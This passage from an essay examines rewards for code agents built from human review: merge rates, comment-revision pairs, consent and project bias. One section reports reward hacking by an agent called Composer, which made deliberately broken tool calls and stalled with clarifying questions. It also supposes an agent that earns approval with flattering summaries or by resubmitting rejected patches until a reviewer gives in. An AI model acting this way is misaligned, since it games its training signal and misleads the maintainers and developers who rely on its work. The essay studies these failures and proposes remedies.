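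One correction is to subtract a project's usual acceptance rate from the score. A merge would then earn 0.16 in a project that accepts 84% of patches and 0.67 in one that accepts 33%. But if a project merges most patches because its contributors send good ones, this would underrate them. GRPO avoids the problem in training by comparing attempts at the same task, but a live project rarely receives eight patches for one issue.

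Another option is to choose projects that decide case by case whether to merge agents' work, because their verdicts should be more informative about the code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the share of deleted lines in a fix strongly predicted acceptance in these projects, but did not predict it in projects that rarely merged agents' work.

### Comments and the revisions that answer them

Suppose a reviewer rejects the thirty-line fix for Django's usernames. The rejection alone doesn't show whether the problem was the length, the pasted copy, the renamed variables or the whole approach. If the reviewer writes "just change the ending of the pattern" and the author does so, the record contains the fault, the reason and a better version. Developers can then train a model to imitate the revision or to rank it above the original, and they can use the reason as a criterion in a rubric.

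Written comments also seem to contain most of the information in a reviewer's decision. Mäntylä explained 69% of the variation in students' decisions about restructuring code using only the number of problems each student listed and whether they wrote anything positive.

The pair is useful only if the revision really answers the comment. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows how this can go wrong. A reviewer points out that a function, `parse_quantity`, accepts −3, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four revisions:

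| Revision | Change | Is the problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reformats the line, so the comment becomes outdated | No |
| 2 | Rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | Partly |
| 3 | Moves the check to a helper function that rejects both | Yes |
| 4 | Changes the helper, which accepts zero again | No |

A training program that paired the comment with revision 1 would teach the model to answer criticism by reformatting.

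Alenezi measured such mistakes using 441 artificial review concerns in small Python programs. One simple rule treats a concern as resolved once the line under the comment has changed. When the problem was still there, this rule marked it as resolved 72.9% of the time. A better method ran three tests for each concern and reran them whenever code they depended on changed. It wrongly marked a concern as resolved 11% of the time and caught 80.4% of the problems that came back.

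Real review histories may give different rates, and these tests work only for concerns about behaviour. If the comment is "use the existing counting function", checking whether the revision complied requires a structural check or a model judge. Beller and colleagues found that real revisions also contain changes nobody asked for, so a model may be unable to identify which part of the revision answers the comment.

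### What a model might learn instead of quality

An agent trained on people's reactions can exploit gaps in how its developers record them. Jackson and colleagues report two examples from Composer. At first they discarded any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. They fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

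They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since people who need working code will complain. This is convincing for broken tool calls but less so for maintainability, because users can't complain about a fault they haven't seen. An agent could earn good reactions with code that works today and a reassuring summary. Training on human preferences has also rewarded length. Kadam cites research on general language models in which most of the rise in reward came from longer responses, though that research didn't look at code quality.

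An agent rewarded for getting its patch merged could also keep resubmitting it until a reviewer gives in. Suppose a patch has a 39% chance of approval in each review, and the agent submits it unchanged up to three times. Its chance of being approved is 1 − 0.61³ = 77%, higher than the 68% for a human reference patch reviewed once. Real reviewers remember what they have rejected, so the gain would be smaller, but an agent could still learn to resubmit rejected patches. Scoring only the first submission, or subtracting something for each round of review, would remove most of this incentive. Too large a penalty would discourage the agent from making revisions that the reviewer wants.

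### Consent and one project's taste

The most informative reactions also require the most private data. Augment's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes improving code suggestions by learning from how programmers use their editors, and states that the company never trains on customers' proprietary code. A method like Echo has to train on the user's code, because its training target is the code the user finally writes. Tencent used its own cloud developers and the Qwen Team used engineers at its company, which makes permission easier to arrange than with outside customers.

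Open-source reviews are public, but maintainers wrote them to improve their projects, usually without expecting them to be used to train a commercial product. Collecting new reviews would be worse, because eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would give volunteers 8,000 pull requests to read, most of them useless to the project. Maintainers already object to this on a small scale. Raskin and colleagues found 13 pull requests that maintainers had rejected because the author was using the project for personal purposes, such as trying out an AI tool.

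A reward built from reviews may also spread the tastes of reviewers on whichever projects supply the most data. Two projects account for about 42% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. The commits used to train Themis all date from before March 2019, so it may reward conventions that some projects have since dropped. If an agent used by millions of programmers learns from such a reward, a preference from one project's reviewers could become the default everywhere, and later projects would then supply training data in the same style.

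Developers could reduce this by giving the reward model a project's own rules and past reviews with the patch, so the same code can score well in one project and badly in another. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. That suits a company whose engineers produce thousands of reactions a day. A project with three maintainers and a few dozen reviews a year has too little data to train its own model, so its agent would have to rely on whatever the maintainers have written down.
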